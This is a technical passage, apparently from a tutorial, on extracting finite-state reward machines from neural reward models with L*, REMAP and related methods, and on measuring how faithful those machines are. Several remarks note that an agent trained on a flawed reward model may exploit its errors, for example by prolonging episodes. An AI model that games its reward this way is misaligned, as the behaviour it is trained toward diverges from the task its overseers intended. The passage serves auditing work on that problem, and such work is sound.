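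They also found that training works poorly with the smallest sufficient memory. On a task that needed exactly eight codes, none of 24 runs succeeded with eight available, while 15 succeeded with sixteen and 23 with twenty-four. A team building a discrete reward model should allow about three times as many states as it expects to need, and minimise afterwards.

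## Querying the reward model with the L* algorithm

The L* algorithm, which Angluin published in 1987, starts from the network's outputs rather than from its hidden states, as grids, clustering and bottlenecks do. It runs the network on a sequence of symbols, records the result, and uses the results so far to decide which histories can share a state and which sequence to run next.

A membership query gives the network's output on one chosen sequence. The name comes from language recognisers, whose output indicates whether the sequence belongs to the language. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the term "output queries" for Mealy and Moore machines. For a reward model, the useful output is the reward for the last step of the sequence. The return would be a poor choice, because two histories with different totals could never lead to the same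 state. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine behaves like the network on every sequence and gives a counterexample if it doesn't. Equivalence queries are harder to answer than membership queries, which take one run of the network each.

### Filling in the table for the Key task

L* records its query results in a table. Each row is a history, each column is an ending, and each entry is the reward on the last step when the ending follows the history. L* treats two histories with identical rows as the same state until a new ending gives them different rewards. This is the Myhill-Nerode test applied to a short list of endings instead of all possible ones.

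In the Mealy form, the table starts with the empty history and one column per symbol. It also needs a row for each one-symbol extension of the empty history, because those rows show where the arrows lead. For a network that has learned the Key task perfectly, the row for `k` is different from the row for the empty history, since `k t` pays 1 and `t` alone pays 0. No existing state matches it, so `k` becomes a second state and the table gains its three extensions:

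| History | then `k` | then `t` | then `n` | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | state A |
| `k` | 0 | 1 | 0 | state B |
| `t` | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| `n` | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| `k k` | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| `k t` | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| `k n` | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

Every extension now matches a state, so the table is closed and L* can build a machine from it. The arrow from a state on a symbol leads to the state that the extended history matches, and its reward is the entry in the state's row and the symbol's column. This gives the correct two-state Key machine after 21 membership queries. The queries need only 15 runs of the model, because it outputs a reward at every step and the six shorter sequences are beginnings of longer ones.

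In the version Fica and Otop describe, the table keeps exactly one history per state. A history becomes a new state only after the network has given it a different reward from each existing state for at least one ending. The proposed machine therefore never has more states than the smallest machine that describes the network exactly.

The Moore form begins with a single column, the empty ending, which records the state's output. On the Key task, the first four rows would all contain 0, and L* would propose a one-state machine that never gives a reward. It would need a counterexample such as `k t` before finding the key.

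### A model that forgets the key

Suppose a faulty model forgets the key after three consecutive `n` steps, and a step in the key zone or the treasure restarts the count. None of the 21 sequences has three `n`s after a `k`, so the table has the same entries as before, and L* proposes the correct Key machine, which matches the task but not the faulty network.

The shortest counterexample is `k n n n t`, for which the machine outputs 1 and the network outputs 0. Angluin's original algorithm adds the counterexample and all its beginnings as rows. A common variant adds its endings as columns, which is easier to follow here. The endings `n t` and `n n t` do the work:

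| History | then `k` | then `t` | then `n` | then `n t` | then `n n t` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `k` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `k n` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `k n n` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The histories `k`, `k n` and `k n n`, which looked identical before, now differ because each has used up a different number of the three steps. One more `n` gives `k n n n`, whose row is all zeros, so the `n` arrow from `k n n` leads back to the state without a key. The machine has four states, and filling the table, including all the extensions, takes 57 different sequences. The fault is visible in the machine as a loop, in which picking up the key and then taking three steps over open floor leads back to the starting state.

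A model that forgot the key after thirty steps would need 31 states, and its shortest counterexample would have 32 symbols. If an analyst drew symbols uniformly at random, the chance that a given stretch of 32 matched that sequence would be about 1 in 1.9 quadrillion. Testing on recorded trajectories would reveal the fault much sooner, because most of their steps are `n`.

The analyst can run any sequence through the reward model, including ones no agent could produce. The four 1s in the first table come from `k t`, `k k t`, `k t t` and `k n t`, which are all impossible in the environment because the key and the treasure are too far apart. To run them, the analyst has to invent coordinates that jump between the zones. The counterexample `k n n n t` is about the shortest trip an agent could make from the key to the treasure, so the machine fails on the first realistic sequence that contains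 both. In the real environment, the model's state would almost always no longer encode the key by the time the agent reached the treasure. On realistic sequences, the model is a one-state machine that never gives a reward. An analyst can avoid the problem by using whole walks as endings, such as "cross the floor and enter the treasure", instead of single symbols.

### Answering equivalence queries

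No one can run a network on every sequence to check that it matches a DFA. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud cite a proof that equivalence between a recurrent network and a DFA is undecidable in general.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav found a practical substitute in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They divide the hidden-state space into regions, as a clustering method would, but start with one region covering everything. Then they explore the proposed machine and the regions side by side:

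- Starting from the initial state, the search feeds each symbol to both the network and the machine. It pairs the region that the network reaches with the state that the machine reaches.
- If the network and the machine give different outputs, the path so far is a counterexample.
- If a region already paired with one machine state comes up again with a different one, the search looks for an ending on which those two states give different outputs. There must be one, because L* proposes only minimal machines. It then runs the network on both paths followed by that ending.
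- If the machine is wrong about either sequence, that sequence is a counterexample. If the machine is right about both, the region mixes hidden states that behave differently, so the search splits the region and starts again.
- The search doesn't continue past a region it has already explored. When nothing is left to explore and no conflict remains, it accepts the machine.

On the perfect Key model, the search first pairs the single region with state A, then pairs it with state B after `k`. The ending `t` separates A from B. The network and the machine both give reward 0 on `t` and 1 on `k t`, so the region is too coarse, and the algorithm splits it into "no key" and "key". The second search finds no conflict, so the algorithm accepts the machine.

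The procedure settles every disagreement by running the network, so every counterexample is genuine. L* adds a state only when the network's outputs on real inputs require it. With clustering, a bad division of the hidden states can add spurious states that survive minimisation. If L* returns a large machine, the network's behaviour is that complicated, at least on the sequences the procedure ran.

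Acceptance is much weaker evidence, as the forgetful model shows. After the split into "no key" and "key", the hidden state after `k n` probably lands in the "key" region. The search has already explored that region, so it stops there without trying a third `n` and accepts the two-state machine.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav take two precautions against this. They supply a few sample sequences to check at every equivalence query, and they make the first split much finer than the later ones, creating up to 1,024 regions by cutting along the ten dimensions on which the conflicting hidden states differ most. If these regions separated `k`, `k n` and `k n n`, the search on the forgetful model would reach `k n n n`, find its hidden state among those without a key, and return the counterexample. Each later split adds only one region, using a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a curved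 boundary around the conflicting hidden state.

Applying this to a skip-connection reward model requires one change to the search. It must check the output for every symbol from every hidden state, because the model's head takes the current features as input along with the hidden state. The original networks accept or reject based on the hidden state alone, so one check per hidden state is enough.

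### Results on language recognisers

The tested networks were all language recognisers with GRU or LSTM layers. On the seven Tomita languages, the method found each correct machine in under two seconds. The researchers then trained 54 networks on random languages with five or ten states and gave each extraction 30 seconds. The method recovered the target language exactly in 36 cases. One LSTM extraction accepted a two-state machine for a five-state language. Most of the other unsuccessful extractions ran out of time, though the last proposed machine usually agreed with its network on more than 99% of the test strings.

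A longer version of *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* repeated the test on 180 networks and added a fuller comparison. These are average results for ten LSTMs with 500 units per layer, each trained on a random ten-state language:

| Method | Time (seconds) | States | Agreement with the network on strings of length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* with region search | 16 | 10 | 100% |
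| The same, without the two precautions | 0.2 | 1.7 | 54% |
| K-means, best of seven values of $k$ | 251 | 11.6 | 89% |
| Grid, two intervals per number | 503 | 64,720 | none of the strings followed to the end |

Without the precautions (second row), the search accepted L*'s first proposal for nearly every network. The grid method ran out of time, and its machine was missing so many transitions that it couldn't process any string of that length. K-means did better on GRUs trained on five-state languages than in this table, matching L*'s accuracy but taking longer.

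For easy languages, random sampling can also replace the region search. With up to 1,000 random strings per equivalence query, it recovered all seven Tomita languages in about ten seconds each. It did worse on balanced parentheses, the language of strings made from the 26 letters and two brackets in which every bracket closes properly. A random four-character string has about a 1 in 615,000 chance of being `(())`.

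The researchers trained a GRU and an LSTM on this language until both classified every training string correctly, then gave each method 400 seconds. No DFA can recognise arbitrarily deep nesting of brackets, so L* produced a series of machines, each handling one more level than the last. With the region search, the machines reached depth 8 for both networks and agreed with them on 99.98% of the training strings. With random sampling, they reached depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM, with agreement of 87% and 94%. The region search found `(())` in about a second, while random sampling took 33 seconds to find a comparable string for the GRU. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced machines that only roughly resembled the language at depth 3 and accepted some unbalanced strings.

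Near the end of the extraction, the search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepted. Random sampling never found this error.

A second LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The region search found that it wrongly accepted `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, none of which has an @ sign, and took less than four seconds to find each. Random sampling found no such strings in 400 seconds, and k-means returned a machine that rejected every string.

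Developers who validate a reward model on held-out trajectories use the same kind of test that the email network passed. If those trajectories come from the same source as the training data, a low error is weak evidence that the model is accurate on the sequences a trained agent will seek out.

### Large machines from badly trained networks

For one LSTM, L* proposed a machine that matched the target language after 9.5 seconds. The language consisted of strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among letters. The search for counterexamples continued for another 85 seconds and then returned `aca11`, which the network accepted although the string has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. By the end of the 400-second run, the machine had grown to 118 states and agreed with the network on at least 99.9% of strings at every length tested. An analyst who had stopped at the first machine would have wrongly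 concluded that the network had learned the language.

The results for the email network were worse. L* proposed a 134-state machine after about three minutes, then ran out of time while refining it. That machine's accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav report that whenever a network had failed to generalise, the procedure quickly found several errors, built a large machine to account for them, and timed out.

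In the longer version, the researchers extracted finite-state machines from 40 imperfectly trained networks with time limits from 50 to 1,000 seconds, and each increase improved accuracy only slightly. Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but in every 1,000-second run at least one refinement of the table took more than 314 seconds. Refinement is slow because the table's rows and columns both grow, and every new combination needs another run of the network. Newer algorithms waste fewer queries, and *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) notes that one of them, L#, outperforms L* and is competitive with another, TTT.

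Long counterexamples make the table larger still, so the region search always returns the shortest one it has found. In the Timer task, L* would first propose a single state that always gives −1 for treasure. The shortest counterexample is fifty `n`s followed by a `t`, and its endings are enough to separate all 51 states at once. The resulting table has about 5,400 entries, which a small reward model can fill in quickly. Long random sequences easily turn up a counterexample, because any sequence with a treasure step after the fiftieth step is one. A search that tries sequences in order of length may stop too soon. Wickramasinghe and colleagues stop once they have gone more than five symbols beyond the last counterexample without finding another, which suits their languages but would miss the Timer switch.

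Their method replaces the support vector machine with a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting hidden states, which is usually faster. They tested it on 27 languages with a ten-second limit. The extracted machine matched the network on every test string for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. For one of the Tomita languages, the machine matched the network on every test string even though the network was right on only 83% of them. An auditor would want this result because the machine reproduces the network's errors.

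The clearest failure was on the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. The LSTM had learned it almost perfectly, but the extracted machine agreed with the LSTM on only 68% of strings. The rule is simple, but a DFA needs 32 states to represent it, one for each combination of the last five symbols. A reward that depends on what happened exactly five steps ago would be hard to extract for the same reason.

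### Real-valued and noisy rewards

L* compares table entries for exact equality. This works for accept/reject outputs, but real-valued rewards need binning before any rows will match. Even then, a reward near a bin edge can land in the wrong bin.

A single wrong entry does more harm in L* than in clustering, because clustering can discard rare transitions by majority vote, whether they are errors or real, and L* has no such step. If one entry in a hundred lands in the wrong bin, about 5% of rows contain an error when the table has five columns, and about 39% do when it has fifty. L* treats each such row as a new state unless an existing row has the same error. Each new state adds one more row per symbol, and those rows can contain errors too. Wrong entries also produce counterexamples, which add columns.

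An analyst can make the entries more stable by running each query several times with different observations. The symbol `t` covers a whole zone, so the analyst can run the query `k n n n t` as twenty realistic trips and record the median reward as the entry. If the twenty rewards fall into different bins, the analyst probably needs a finer alphabet.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted machines from language models, which output a probability for each possible next symbol. They treated two probabilities as equal when they were within a set tolerance, and they compared the probability of the next symbol given the history rather than the probability of the whole sequence. In a reward model, the step reward corresponds to the next-symbol probability and the return to the probability of the whole sequence.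 With a tolerance, the analyst does not need to choose bin edges, but the grouping can again depend on the order in which the algorithm processes the histories.

### Learning from comparisons

Some reward models, such as those trained on human choices between clips, have no natural scale, so only their comparisons deserve trust. Hsiung and colleagues' REMAP algorithm replaces membership queries with preference queries. Each preference query compares two sequences to determine which has the higher value, or whether they tie.

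REMAP fills the table with placeholders instead of numbers. It uses comparisons to sort the sequences and gives tied sequences the same placeholder. In the Key task, this leaves two placeholders, $x$ and $y$, with $x<y$. Rows match when their placeholders match, so the algorithm can find the states and transitions before it has any reward values.

A constraint solver then picks values from a fixed list of possible outputs. If the list is 0 and 1, the only choice is $x=0$ and $y=1$. If the list also contains 0.5, the solver might choose $y=0.5$, giving a machine with the right structure but the wrong reward. The next equivalence query returns a counterexample such as `k t` together with its true value, which fixes $y$ at 1.

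Every counterexample either reveals a missing state or determines an output value, so REMAP needs at most $n+v-1$ equivalence queries for a machine with $n$ states and $v$ possible outputs. As a Moore machine, the Key task has three states and two outputs, so the limit is four. In the experiments, REMAP made about $0.21\,N\ln N$ comparisons, where $N$ is the number of distinct sequences in the table. For 1,000 sequences, this gives about 1,460 comparisons, whereas L* would use 1,000 membership queries.

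Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm on 14 reward machines for two grid worlds, in which an agent delivers coffee and mail or gathers materials to build tools. With exact equivalence queries, the algorithm always found the correct machine. With equivalence queries based on random samples, it found the correct machine more often as the number of samples grew. The answers to its queries came from the known reward machines and were always consistent. The researchers left inconsistent preferences for future work, so the results don't yet apply to human judges.

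A network meets the consistency requirement automatically because its comparisons come from numbers. Without bins, however, ties would be so rare that almost every sequence would form its own group. Comparisons solve the problem of scale but not noise.

REMAP's comparisons also differ from the ones that reward models learn from. REMAP ranks sequences by the output of the final state, so `k t n` and `k n n` tie because both end on open floor. A preference model compares returns and should prefer `k t n`, which collected a treasure on the way. Returns can't replace the final outputs, because a running total keeps taking new values and REMAP needs a fixed list of possible outputs. An analyst would have to run the network on each sequence, take the reward from the last step, and use those rewards only to rank the sequences.

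Ranking trajectories requires the reward values, not just their order. If the steps in a task give rewards of 0, 1 or 3, one step with reward 3 is worth more than two steps with reward 1. A machine that has the right order but the values 0, 1 and 1.5 ranks these two trajectories the wrong way round. REMAP avoids this only because its equivalence queries supply true values, so the reward model's values must be reliable at least for those queries.

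### Networks without a recurrent state

Membership queries use only the model's outputs, so L* can be applied to models without a recurrent hidden state. Many reward models are transformers, which process the whole sequence each time and have no such state to cluster or pass through a bottleneck.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied a Moore version of L* to small transformers trained on regular languages. They kept the region search for equivalence queries, but divided up the activations just before the final output layer instead of a recurrent state. On five of their seven languages, the method recovered the target machine from all three transformers they trained.

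The transformers trained on Parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, were reliable only on strings shorter than the 32 symbols they had trained on. On strings of length 100, their accuracy over the last ten positions was 46%. Two of the three extractions still accepted the correct Parity machine within a quarter of a second, because the search had examined only short strings. That machine agreed with the networks on long strings only about half the time, so an auditor who trusted it would have missed the networks' failure.

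*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) does not use activations and answers equivalence queries with random samples, so the method works on any network that accepts or rejects its input. More samples justify more confidence that the automaton and the network rarely disagree under the sampling distribution, but an agent may learn to exploit the rare disagreements.

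Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers on accepted strings only. Many languages have a state from which no continuation can be accepted, such as the state after the first 0 in the language of strings containing only 1s. Accepted strings never enter that state, and the transformers didn't learn it. On the all-1s language, they got none of the last ten positions right in a test that included rejected strings. The extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly and were the target machine without the rejecting state. A reward model that learned only from successful runs could have the same gap, with no state for "the robot has already dropped the cup", and might keep rewarding the steps that follow.

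## Measuring how closely the machine follows the reward model

Unlike clustering and bottleneck insertion, L* searches for counterexamples and stops when it finds none. With any of these methods, an analyst still has to measure fidelity by running the machine and the reward model on the same sequences and comparing their outputs.

For language recognisers, *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) measures fidelity as the share of sequences in a data set that get the same label from the network and the machine. Slimi and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of disagreement. False accepts come from an abstraction that is too coarse, and false rejects can come from recording too few sequences. The same distinction applies to rewards, because a machine can give a reward where the network doesn't or withhold one that the network gives.

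### Four ways to compare rewards

A reward model outputs a number at every step, and its users add those numbers up, so one percentage is not enough. Four measures cover most uses:

- the share of steps on which the machine and the network give the same reward level;
- the average size of the difference between their step rewards;
- the average size of the difference between their returns;
- the share of trajectory pairs that they rank the same way.

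Take two 100-step trajectories in the Key task and a network that has learned the task perfectly. In P, the agent collects the key, spends one step in the treasure zone, wanders over open floor for forty steps, and comes back for three more treasure steps. In Q, it collects the key and spends two steps in a row in the treasure zone. The network's returns are 4 and 2. Here is how four faulty machines do:

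| Machine | Steps at the right level | Average step error | Average return error | Ranking of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 97% | 0.03 | 3 | tie |
| Pays each reward one step late | 97% | 0.03 | 0 | right |
| Forgets the key after thirty steps of open floor | 98.5% | 0.015 | 1.5 | wrong |
| Adds 0.04 to every reward | 100% | 0.04 | 4 | right |

The first two machines have identical step scores, but the second gets both returns right and the first gets neither. The third has the smallest step error, yet it is the only one that ranks Q above P. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the network's returns imply an 88% chance that a person prefers P, while the third machine's imply 27%. The fourth machine has perfect levels but the worst returns. It ranks P and Q correctly only because they are equally long. Over 100 extra steps, its surplus adds as much reward as four treasure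 steps, so an agent trained on it would learn to prolong its episodes.

When rewards are rare, 97% agreement with the reward model is a poor score, because a machine that ignores its input can reach it. The same thing happens with language recognisers. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in extracting simpler models from recurrent networks and transformers. The organisers scored entries against the networks' outputs, even when they had the true labels. On one task, two entries had error rates of 7.3% and 92.7%, which add up to 100%, as they would if one entry rejected every sequence and the other accepted every sequence. The winning entry's error rate was 0.75%.

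Squared error needs a baseline too. In the contest's second track, the networks output probabilities. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, report mean squared errors of at most one millionth for their winning entry. But the organisers' simple baseline also stayed below one millionth, and on one task the winner's error was 72% of the baseline's. Dividing by the variation in the network's own rewards gives a number that is easier to interpret:

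$$E=\frac{\sum_t (m_t-r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t-\bar r)^2}.$$

Here $m_t$ is the machine's reward at step $t$, $r_t$ is the network's, and $\bar r$ is the network's average reward. A machine that matches the network's reward at every step scores 0, and one that always outputs $\bar r$ scores 1. The first two machines in the table score 1.03, the third 0.52 and the fourth 0.05.

### What a sample of sequences proves

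Suppose an analyst draws 299 sequences at random and finds no disagreement between the machine and the network. If they disagreed on 1% or more of such sequences, the chance of 299 agreements in a row would be at most $0.99^{299}$, or 4.95%. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below $\epsilon$ takes about $3/\epsilon$ sequences without a disagreement.

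This reasoning requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, made after the machine is final. The steps of one trajectory depend on each other, so three trajectories of 100 steps count as three draws, not 300. Sequences that L* queried while building the machine don't count as draws. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* makes this point about its own log of queries. A sequence that contradicts the hypothesis refutes it, but a log without one supports no bound, because the learning algorithm chose the queries.

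*PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) describes how Angluin replaced equivalence queries with samples of this kind. The resulting machine is "probably approximately correct", where "approximately" refers to the error $\epsilon$ and "probably" to the confidence $1-\delta$. L* may run many such checks, and each one is another chance for a bad machine to pass. The remedy is to make later checks stricter. At the $i$-th check, the sample size is

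$$n_i=\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\ln 2\right),$$

which gives that check a failure chance of at most $\delta/2^i$, so all the failure chances together stay below $\delta$. With a 1% error and 95% confidence, the first check needs 369 sequences and the tenth needs 993.

Requiring no disagreement is too strict for most reward models. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) allows some disagreement when extracting register automata from LSTM and transformer classifiers. Register automata are finite-state machines that can also store a few input values and compare later inputs with them. Each candidate machine is tested on 600 fresh sequences and passes if it disagrees with the network on at most 30. Passing shows, with 95% confidence, that the machine agrees with the network on at least 90% of sequences from the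 distribution used for the test. If the analyst may test up to ten candidates, the same confidence requires 1,060 sequences for each. Agreement for the accepted machines was at least 95.2%, with a median of 99.6%.

Estimating the return error takes larger samples because returns can differ so much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two returns over 100 steps can be up to 100 apart. Hoeffding's inequality, which Hong and colleagues use, then requires about 15,000 trajectories to estimate the average return error to within 1.

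None of these bounds is very informative about sequences that the distribution rarely produces. There are 59,049 sequences of ten symbols over a three-symbol alphabet, so a uniform draw has a 1 in 59,049 chance of producing `k n n n n n n n n t`. A machine that is wrong only on this sequence has a 99.5% chance of passing a test with 299 uniform draws. Yet the sequence is an ordinary walk from the key to the treasure, and an agent trained on the reward model would take it constantly.

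### How small errors build up

An analyst who has divided the hidden states into regions can check the machine one transition at a time. For each step, the analyst finds the region of the network's current hidden state and checks whether the machine's transition from it leads to the region of the next hidden state. But this check resets the machine to the correct state before every step. In use, the machine runs on its own from the first symbol, and one wrong transition can leave it in the wrong state for the rest of the trajectory.

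Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a wrong transition from which the machine never recovers. The chance that it is in the wrong state after $T$ steps is $1-0.999^T$, which is 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000. Over a 100-step trajectory, the machine spends an average of 4.9% of its steps in the wrong state, 49 times the per-step error rate.

Recovery greatly reduces the share of steps a machine spends in the wrong state. If a machine in the wrong state has a 10% chance per step of returning to the right one, that share never rises above about 1%. How easily a machine recovers depends on the task. A Key machine that misses the key stays wrong until the agent next crosses the key zone. A Timer machine whose count is one step behind gives at most one wrong reward, at the switch, and then reaches the same "switched" state as a correct machine.

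The constant error chance is a simplification, because a deterministic machine makes the same mistake every time the same situation arises. The 9.5% of trajectories with a disagreement could all contain one particular event, and an agent that learned to seek that event would trigger the mistake in every episode. For each trajectory, an analyst should therefore record the machine's state and the symbol at the first disagreement. If most first disagreements occur at the same transition, that transition is the part of the machine to refine.

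### Which sequences to test

The first step is to compare the machine with the reward model on held-out data that was not used in the extraction. Muškardin and colleagues extracted a 7,708-state DFA from a recurrent network in the contest. It agreed with the network on every sequence in the contestants' validation set, which the team had also used to look for counterexamples, but it was wrong on 7.5% of the sequences in the organisers' hidden test set.

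Longer trajectories test the machine's loops. Reporting fidelity separately for 100, 200 and 500 steps helps because an average over mixed lengths hides a steady decline in fidelity as length increases.

Random sequences hardly ever reach some parts of a machine, such as the last state of the 31-state machine for a model that forgets the key. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) addresses this by picking a random state as a target, steering towards it with some random inputs mixed in, and then picking another target. For a reward model, the steering has to use movements that an agent could make. The analyst should report fidelity for each transition, since an overall average mostly reflects the most frequently used ones. A transition that shows no errors in 30 independent trajectories could still be wrong up to 9.5% of the time, at 95% confidence.

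Hong and colleagues also test the machine near sequences on which it agrees with the network. For each of these, their checker looks for a nearby sequence that changes the machine's label, then runs the network on it. In the runs that reached a verdict, they found 1,837 sequences that changed the machine's label but not the network's. In the Key task, changing the `k` in `k n n n n t` to an `n` turns the machine's final reward from 1 to 0, so an analyst would reroute the agent just outside the key zone and check that the network's reward drops too.

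The most important test sequences come from an agent trained on the reward model, which visits places that the labelled trajectories did not. Sampling bounds can be much weaker for this agent. If it produces some trajectories up to $c$ times as often as the test distribution does, a disagreement rate below 1% on the test distribution guarantees only a rate below $c$% for the agent, which is uninformative at $c=100$. The analyst should therefore draw fresh samples from the agent's own behaviour at several stages of training. Sequences from an agent trained on the machine's rewards are also useful, because that agent will seek out places where the machine gives too much reward. An agent trained on the reward model has no reason to visit them.

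### Choosing between machines of different size

Larger machines usually fit better, so a fidelity score means little without a state count. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* makes the same point about comparing extraction algorithms. For the network behind the 7,708-state DFA, a 200-state machine misclassified about 12% of the hidden test sequences. The 7,708-state DFA has almost 39 times as many states but removes less than half of those errors.

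The right size for the machine also depends on its purpose. For another network in the contest, an 18-state machine disagreed with the network on about 2 in 100,000 test sequences, but a stronger search found many counterexamples, and adding them made the machine much larger. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the network learned a regular language but fails to generalise to some sequences. The small machine better summarises what the network usually does. An auditor also needs the exceptions, and can get both by keeping the small machine and listing the sequences on which it and the larger one disagree.

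The analyst can extract machines of increasing size, choose the smallest one that meets a tolerance on all four measures, and then measure its fidelity again on sequences not used to choose it. The tolerance should apply separately to each source of test sequences, so that good scores on sequences from random behaviour can't hide bad scores on sequences from a trained agent.

The contest shows how hard it is to include size in a single score. Fidelity counted for half, and memory use and running time for a quarter each, all relative to the original network. But the software around each entry used about 120 megabytes even for a model that always gave the same answer, while Muškardin and colleagues put a 1,000-state DFA with ten symbols at 37 kilobytes. On the tasks with almost no errors, memory use largely decided the ranking, though it depended little on the machines themselves. For a person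 who has to read the machine, the number of states and transitions after minimisation is a better measure of size.

The number of reward levels also affects the machine's size. In the probability track, Muškardin and colleagues sorted the observed outputs, divided them into 10 to 200 groups of equal size, and used each group's average as an output. Their machines had between 55 and 1,412 states. Groups of equal size would work badly for a rare reward. If 2% of steps have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, then with 10 groups the top group averages 0.2, and the machine would output 0.2 for every step with reward 1.

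### State machines as test tools for recurrent networks

Software testers measure how much of a program their tests exercise, known as coverage, and researchers have used extracted state machines to do the same for recurrent networks. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) proposed the first such criteria in *DeepCruiser*. They reduced a speech-recognition network's hidden states to a few dimensions, divided these into a grid, and recorded the transitions between cells on training data. Two of their criteria count the cells that tests visit, including cells just beyond those seen in training, and three concern transitions. Their test generator altered recordings, for instance by adding background noise, and kept the altered versions that increased coverage. Finer grids distinguished test inputs better, and tests that increased coverage helped to find defects.

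*DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) replaced the grid with k-means clusters and proposed scores for choosing the number of clusters. Purity is the share of final hidden states whose predicted label is the most common one in their cluster. Unlike the ambiguity score, purity can be computed without the true machine. Richness is the average number of final hidden states per cluster, counting only clusters that contain any. Goodness is $\text{purity}^{10}\times\text{richness}$. With 1,000 final hidden states, ten clusters with a purity of 0.95 have a goodness of about 60, while fifty perfectly pure clusters have a goodness of 20.

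These scores can mislead when rewards are rare. If the reward level serves as the label and 98% of the hidden states have a reward of 0, a single cluster scores 817 and beats both. The fourth measure, scale, catches this case. It is the number of clusters that contain final states divided by the number of labels, and Golshanrad and Faghih reject any value below 1.

DeepCover's machine can't replace the network, because the network still computes each next state and output. Purity therefore doesn't measure whether the transitions are right, and the fidelity measures above don't apply. The machine is useful for finding where the network makes mistakes. On classifiers of handwritten digits and spoken commands, the network's accuracy on inputs in the covered areas differed significantly from its overall accuracy. A second model, trained on features of the state machine, ranked a random misclassified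 input as more likely to be an error than a random correctly classified one more than 80% of the time.

Later work extends coverage to other systems. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists criteria for reinforcement-learning agents, such as whether tests reach the edges of the state space that the agent explored in training. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applies an older kind of coverage, based on individual neurons, to transformer language models.

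DeepCover's most useful idea for reward models is its rule for unfamiliar hidden states. If a hidden state at the edge of the clustered region is too far from its cluster's centre, DeepCover assigns it to a new state instead of the nearest old one. An analyst can apply the same rule to a trained agent's trajectories and count the steps that fall outside every cluster. On those steps, the machine's reward is a guess, even if the machine matched the network on every earlier test.

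## Testing whether the machine matches the task

Fidelity measures only how well the extracted machine copies the reward model. To check the extracted machine against the task, an analyst needs a second machine, written by hand from the rule that the simulated judges follow.

### Running two machines side by side

The check feeds the same symbols to both machines and tracks the pair of states they reach. Starting from the pair of initial states, it tries every symbol, compares the two rewards and records the resulting pair if it is new. It repeats this from each new pair, in the order found, until two rewards differ or no unexplored pairs remain.

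Take the model that forgets the key after three steps of open floor. L* extracted four states from it: "none" for no key, and K0, K1 and K2, where the number counts the `n` steps since the agent last touched the key or the treasure. The true Key machine has the states A (no key) and B (key held). The search finds five pairs:

| Task state, extracted state | Shortest way there | Task pays on `t` | Extracted machine pays on `t` |
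|---|---|---|---|
| A, none | (start) | 0 | 0 |
| B, K0 | `k` | 1 | 1 |
| B, K1 | `k n` | 1 | 1 |
| B, K2 | `k n n` | 1 | 1 |
| B, none | `k n n n` | 1 | 0 |

The shortest sequence on which the rewards differ is therefore `k n n n t`. One machine has two states and the other has four, which makes eight pairs, so with three symbols the search needs at most 24 comparisons. If it finds no difference, the machines give the same rewards on sequences of any length. This guarantee applies to the extracted machine, not the network.

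The search also shows how large a disagreement can get. In the pair (B, none), another `t` leads back to (B, none), so the return falls short by 1 for every step the agent spends in the treasure.

Some differences involve sequences that the environment never produces. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, exclude these by tracking the agent's position along with the two machine states. Suppose the Key task is set in a column of five cells, with the key at the bottom, three cells of floor, and the treasure at the top. The agent starts in the middle and moves at most one cell per step. The search now covers 40 combinations instead of 8, and the shortest difference becomes `n n k n n n t`, a sequence the agent could produce. A machine that went wrong only on `k` followed immediately by `t` would correctly pass, because the agent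 can't get from the key to the treasure in one step.

The number of combinations also limits how long the sequences have to be. If a sequence visits the same combination twice, you can cut the steps between the visits and still end in the same place with the same two machine states. Shehab and colleagues use this argument to show that histories of length $|S|u^2$ are always enough for their learning problem, where $|S|$ is the number of places and $u$ the largest number of machine states. In a task where a robot patrols four rooms, this limit is 256 steps, but histories of length 6 were enough.

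The test needs a tolerance when rewards are real-valued. Without one, an extracted machine that gives a reward of 0.97 where the task gives 1 would fail at `k t`, and the search would stop before reaching a serious mismatch. If the model learned from comparisons, the analyst should also rescale the machine's rewards before the test.

### Why fitting every label is not enough

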